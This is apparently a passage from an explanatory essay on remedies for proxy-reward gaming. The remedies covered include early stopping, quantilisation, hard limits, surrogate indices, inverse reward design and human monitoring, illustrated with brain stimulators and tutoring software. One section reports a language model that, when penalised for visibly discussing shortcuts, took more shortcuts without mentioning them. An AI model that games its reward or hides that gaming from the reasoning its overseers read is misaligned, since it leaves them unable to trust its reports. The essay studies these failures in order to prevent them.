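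Even a good base policy would not be enough for the stimulator, because the bound assumes that the true reward depends only on the recorded situation and action. The Duke controllers' record of the situation did not include tremor.

### Optimising less

When the true reward rises and then falls during training, a designer could stop near the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for doing this without seeing the true reward. It treats policies as points on a map, as in the proof that useful proxies are nearly always hackable, and each reward increases at a constant rate in one direction across the map.

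Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches the boundary of the set of possible policies. It then has to follow the boundary, so it turns away from that direction. Suppose the designer knows that the direction that raises the true reward fastest is at most 40 degrees from the proxy's. Any step less than 50 degrees from the proxy's direction then also raises the true reward, because it is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction. The stopping rule ends training when the next step would be 50 degrees or more from the proxy's direction.

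The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every test, but it lost 10 to 44% of the reward on average. That is a large loss, because most training runs did not need the rule. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs with randomly generated rewards in small artificial environments. This percentage depends on how Karwowski and colleagues generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often clinics or schools would have the problem.

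The rule also requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, and the base policy's records may not be enough to find one. In the A, B and C example, the correlation is fairly high at 0.62, but the angle is about 136 degrees. The correlation gives state C little weight because the base policy is rarely there, while the angle weights all three states equally. The rule would not allow any training when the angle is above 90 degrees.

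In language models, there are other signs that it is time to stop training. Wang and colleagues describe methods that look for unusual patterns in a reward model's internal representations, or for a sharp drop in the strength of activity in the trained model's final layer. These methods do not need the true reward, but researchers developed them for large language models, and it is unclear whether a small stimulation controller would show similar signs.

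Jessica Taylor proposed another way to optimise less, called quantilisation. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, instead of always taking the highest-ranked one.

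With *q* at 0.1, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the base policy's actions have hidden costs averaging 0.02 points, the quantiliser's hidden costs therefore average at most 0.2. If the system in the A, B and C example could choose freely among the base policy's moments, the results would be:

| Share of moments eligible | Time in C | True reward |
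|---|---|---|
| All (the base policy) | 1% | 0.465 |
| Top 50% | 2% | 0.92 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Top 2% | 50% | −1 |

Choosing from the top half almost doubles the true reward, but choosing from less than about the top 7.5% does worse than the base policy. The designer needs some idea of the hidden harms to pick a safe fraction.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that quantilization's guarantee applies only if the people demonstrating the task avoid most of the harm that the proxy leaves out, and if there is a limit to how far the proxy can underestimate an action's value. Without that limit, imitating the demonstrations or fully optimising the proxy gives a better guarantee.

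Carey also tested quantilisers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. They beat ordinary optimisation in all three, but only the strictest quantiliser did substantially better than imitating all of the demonstrations, and only in one task. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the conditions for the guarantee. Carey suggests that errors in learning from limited examples may explain such gaps between theory and practice.

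A clinic could apply the same idea by imitating the half of its recorded stimulation sessions with the lowest beta power, instead of searching for the lowest beta power achievable. If beta power turned out to be a good guide, the clinic would see a smaller improvement than that search would have produced.

### Setting hard limits

A policy will still take a penalised action if the rest of the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. A hard limit prevents this. In the A, B and C example, limiting time in C to 1% would let the policy spend the other 99% in A, for a true reward of 0.96. That is higher than either the divergence penalty or the quantilisers in the table achieved, but a designer has to know that C is dangerous to set this limit.

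Clinicians have this kind of knowledge about stimulation, and they use it to set the lowest and highest current for each patient. These limits don't correct a misleading signal, so if an implant misreads walking as high beta power, it will still raise the current, but only up to the clinician's maximum. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that the safeguards in today's implants amount to limits on the current, smoothing of the signal and short pauses after each change. They consider these insufficient against interference from movement.

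Limits are harder to choose for a tutor. Olukola and Rahimi scored each teaching action by how much thinking it requires, from 0 for encouragement to 0.3 for a hint, 0.8 for an exercise and 1 for a challenge problem. Their constrained tutor had to average at least 0.4 over every ten steps. Four challenge problems and six steps of encouragement meet that average, so the tutor could spend 60% of its steps on encouragement, which teaches nothing, and still follow the rule. In the simulation it used encouragement far less than that, but the rule alone did not ensure this.

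The scores are also a matter of judgement. Olukola and Rahimi based them on established theories of learning, then tested whether raising or lowering most of them by 20% changed the ranking of their four tutors. Raising them did not, but lowering them reversed the order of the constrained tutor and the tutor rewarded only for mastery. The thinking requirement was clearly useful, because the tutor fell into repeating a single action when the researchers removed it.

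As Laidlaw and colleagues point out, constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing limits, but limits can be easier to design. A clinician may be unable to write a formula for a good day with Parkinson's disease but still know which current makes a patient's speech slur. A teacher may be sure that students need some unaided problems before an exam without knowing the ideal number.

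The evidence from people is encouraging but indirect. The Taipei tutor, whose students did better on an unaided exam, had to give every student a minimum number of hard problems. ADAPT-PD and the Duke trials kept the current within limits set by clinicians. None of these studies compared the same policy with and without its limits, and removing them from an implant for a trial would be hard to justify. The limits may therefore explain much of the benefit, but these studies can't show how much.

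### Improving the signal

The obvious remedy for a proxy that omits something important is to measure what it omits. Koeglsperger and colleagues list several signals that could supplement beta power, including a rhythm of about 4 to 6 cycles per second that accompanies tremor at rest, and readings from wearable sensors that detect tremor and difficulty walking. A controller that used these signals would be less likely to improve the beta reading at the expense of tremor control.

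Patients' own reports could add information that no sensor detects. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe these reports as an established way to judge treatment but still exploratory as a way to control it, because they arrive infrequently and depend on patients remembering to give them. A few reports a day aren't enough to set the current every two seconds, but they could help a clinician, or a slower program, adjust the thresholds.

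Once a measure is part of the reward, it is no longer an independent check on whether training worked. If a controller were trained to reduce the tremor recorded by a wearable sensor, researchers would need another way to find out whether tremor had improved.

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang offer a principled way to combine several early measurements in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Using people whose long-term outcomes are known, a researcher first fits a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measurements:

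index = expected long-term outcome, given the early measurements

The researcher then calculates the index for people in a new experiment and compares it between the groups. In a Californian job-training programme, employment over the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. Using the index also reduced the standard error by 35% compared with using the nine-year outcome directly.

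The difference in the index equals the difference in the outcome only if the early measurements capture the treatment's whole effect and have the same relationship to the outcome in the old and new groups. The first requirement is Prentice's demanding condition for a surrogate, applied to a set of measurements. A school could build an index from unaided answers, hints and time per problem, and use it to compare two tutors months before an exam. Training a tutor to maximise the index would be riskier, because the tutor could change how those measurements relate to exam results.

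Inverse reward design takes the proxy as it is but interprets it more cautiously. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues treat a designer's reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

where the middle term is the chance that a designer with that true reward would have written this proxy for those situations. In one of their simulated examples, a designer writes a reward for a robot crossing grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. The reward was never meant to cover lava, so many true rewards remain possible, including some in which lava is terrible. A cautious planner goes around it.

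The same reasoning would keep a policy out of state C if the designer had considered only A and B. It is less useful when the designer leaves out something that occurs in ordinary situations. Tremor was present in the clinic when the Duke team wrote its reward, but the software can't infer that tremor matters unless some measurement of it is among the possible components of the true reward.

When the proxy is a learned grader, designers can also update it as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues describe methods that collect new judgements on the policy's latest behaviour and retrain the grader, so that an exploit earns less reward in the next round. If an AI supplies those judgements, the policy and the grader can start making the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the process needs either fresh human judgements or a grader trained specifically to resist the policy's exploits.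 A clinic with four patients can't buy human judgements in bulk the way a language-model developer can.

### Penalising visible gaming

Penalising a system for exploiting its reward can work when the penalty applies to the harmful behaviour itself, as it did for the simulated tutor that lost reward for giving away answers. Penalising signs of gaming is more dangerous, because the system can avoid the penalty by hiding those signs.

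*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who judged progress by reading the model's reasoning would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

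Wang and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey and describe two alternatives. One is to train a model, before reinforcement learning begins, to acknowledge when a misleading cue has influenced it. The other is to ask the model for a separate report after the task and reward the report only for honesty, so that admitting a shortcut doesn't lower the reward for the task. Both methods keep evidence of the problem visible, but someone still has to use it to change the task or the reward.

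People can hide gaming too. If a tutoring program deducted marks from students who clicked through hints within two seconds, some would learn to wait three seconds. The program's logs would then show less gaming even if students were learning no more. Awarding marks only for unaided work would be harder to game, because a student can't meet that requirement by clicking more slowly.

### Checks outside the training loop

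None of these methods can guarantee that people are better off, so an organisation also needs a way to check whether they are and the authority to act on what it finds. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues propose one form of record-keeping in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A Reward Report states what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal and what side effects they expect. The designers update it as the system changes, which matters when a system keeps learning after approval.

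Such a report on the Duke stimulator could have listed tremor as a symptom the reward ignored and described how clinicians would watch for it. Gilbert and colleagues demonstrate the format on systems that include a chatbot and a film recommender. Their examples show that people can write these reports, but they don't show that patients or students do better as a result, and the reports might become paperwork that nobody reads.

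Regular human measurement has a better record. In CAST and ACCORD, researchers counted deaths while the drugs were improving the marker, and they stopped treatments because of those deaths. In the Duke study, patients' ratings and symptom measurements revealed problems with a policy that scored well on its reward. These checks worked because the measurements were separate from whatever the treatment was adjusting, but they detected harm only after people had experienced it.

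Small organisations may struggle to detect anything but severe harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations in learning gains, a course needs about 390 students under each of two policies. The North Carolina course had 140 students in its fifth year, so at that size the comparison would take more than five years. Detecting a fall of 0.5 standard deviations would require only about 63 students under each policy, which the course could enrol in one year.

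Checking more often also makes false alarms more likely. If a clinic tests a harmless policy every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Researchers running clinical trials allow for this by requiring stronger evidence each time they check the results before the trial ends. A clinic or school could do the same, and decide before adopting a policy how large a loss would lead it to stop.

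Someone must then be able to withdraw the policy. For software this can be easy if the organisation has kept the old policy and people can safely return to it. The FDA's experience with accelerated approval suggests that authority matters as well as evidence, since many confirmatory trials ran late while the agency had few ways to enforce its deadlines. A developer who earns money from a policy has an incentive to dispute a bad result, so a hospital or school should be able to switch the policy off without the developer's consent.

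Each remedy deals with some of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms better than others:

| Remedy | Regressional (selecting lucky scores) | Extremal (unfamiliar situations) | Causal (acting on the signal breaks its link to the outcome) | Adversarial (people respond with their own goals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying close to the base policy | Limits the effect | Strong, if the estimate of *r* is sound | Partial; misses causes absent from the records | Weak; people may change even if the policy hardly does |
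| Stopping early or quantilising | Limits the effect | Partial; depends on where the designer stops | Partial | Weak |
| Hard limits | None | Strong for dangers known in advance | Partial; can ban a known shortcut | Partial; people may meet the rule without the effort |
| A better signal | Strong | Partial; the new signal may also fail in unfamiliar situations | Strong only if the new measures capture the missing causes | Partial, until people adapt |
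| Penalising visible gaming | None | Weak | Weak | Can backfire by hiding the gaming |
| Separate human measurement and power to withdraw | Reveals how much of the gain was luck | Detects harm after it occurs | Detects harm after it occurs | Detects harm unless people also game the check |
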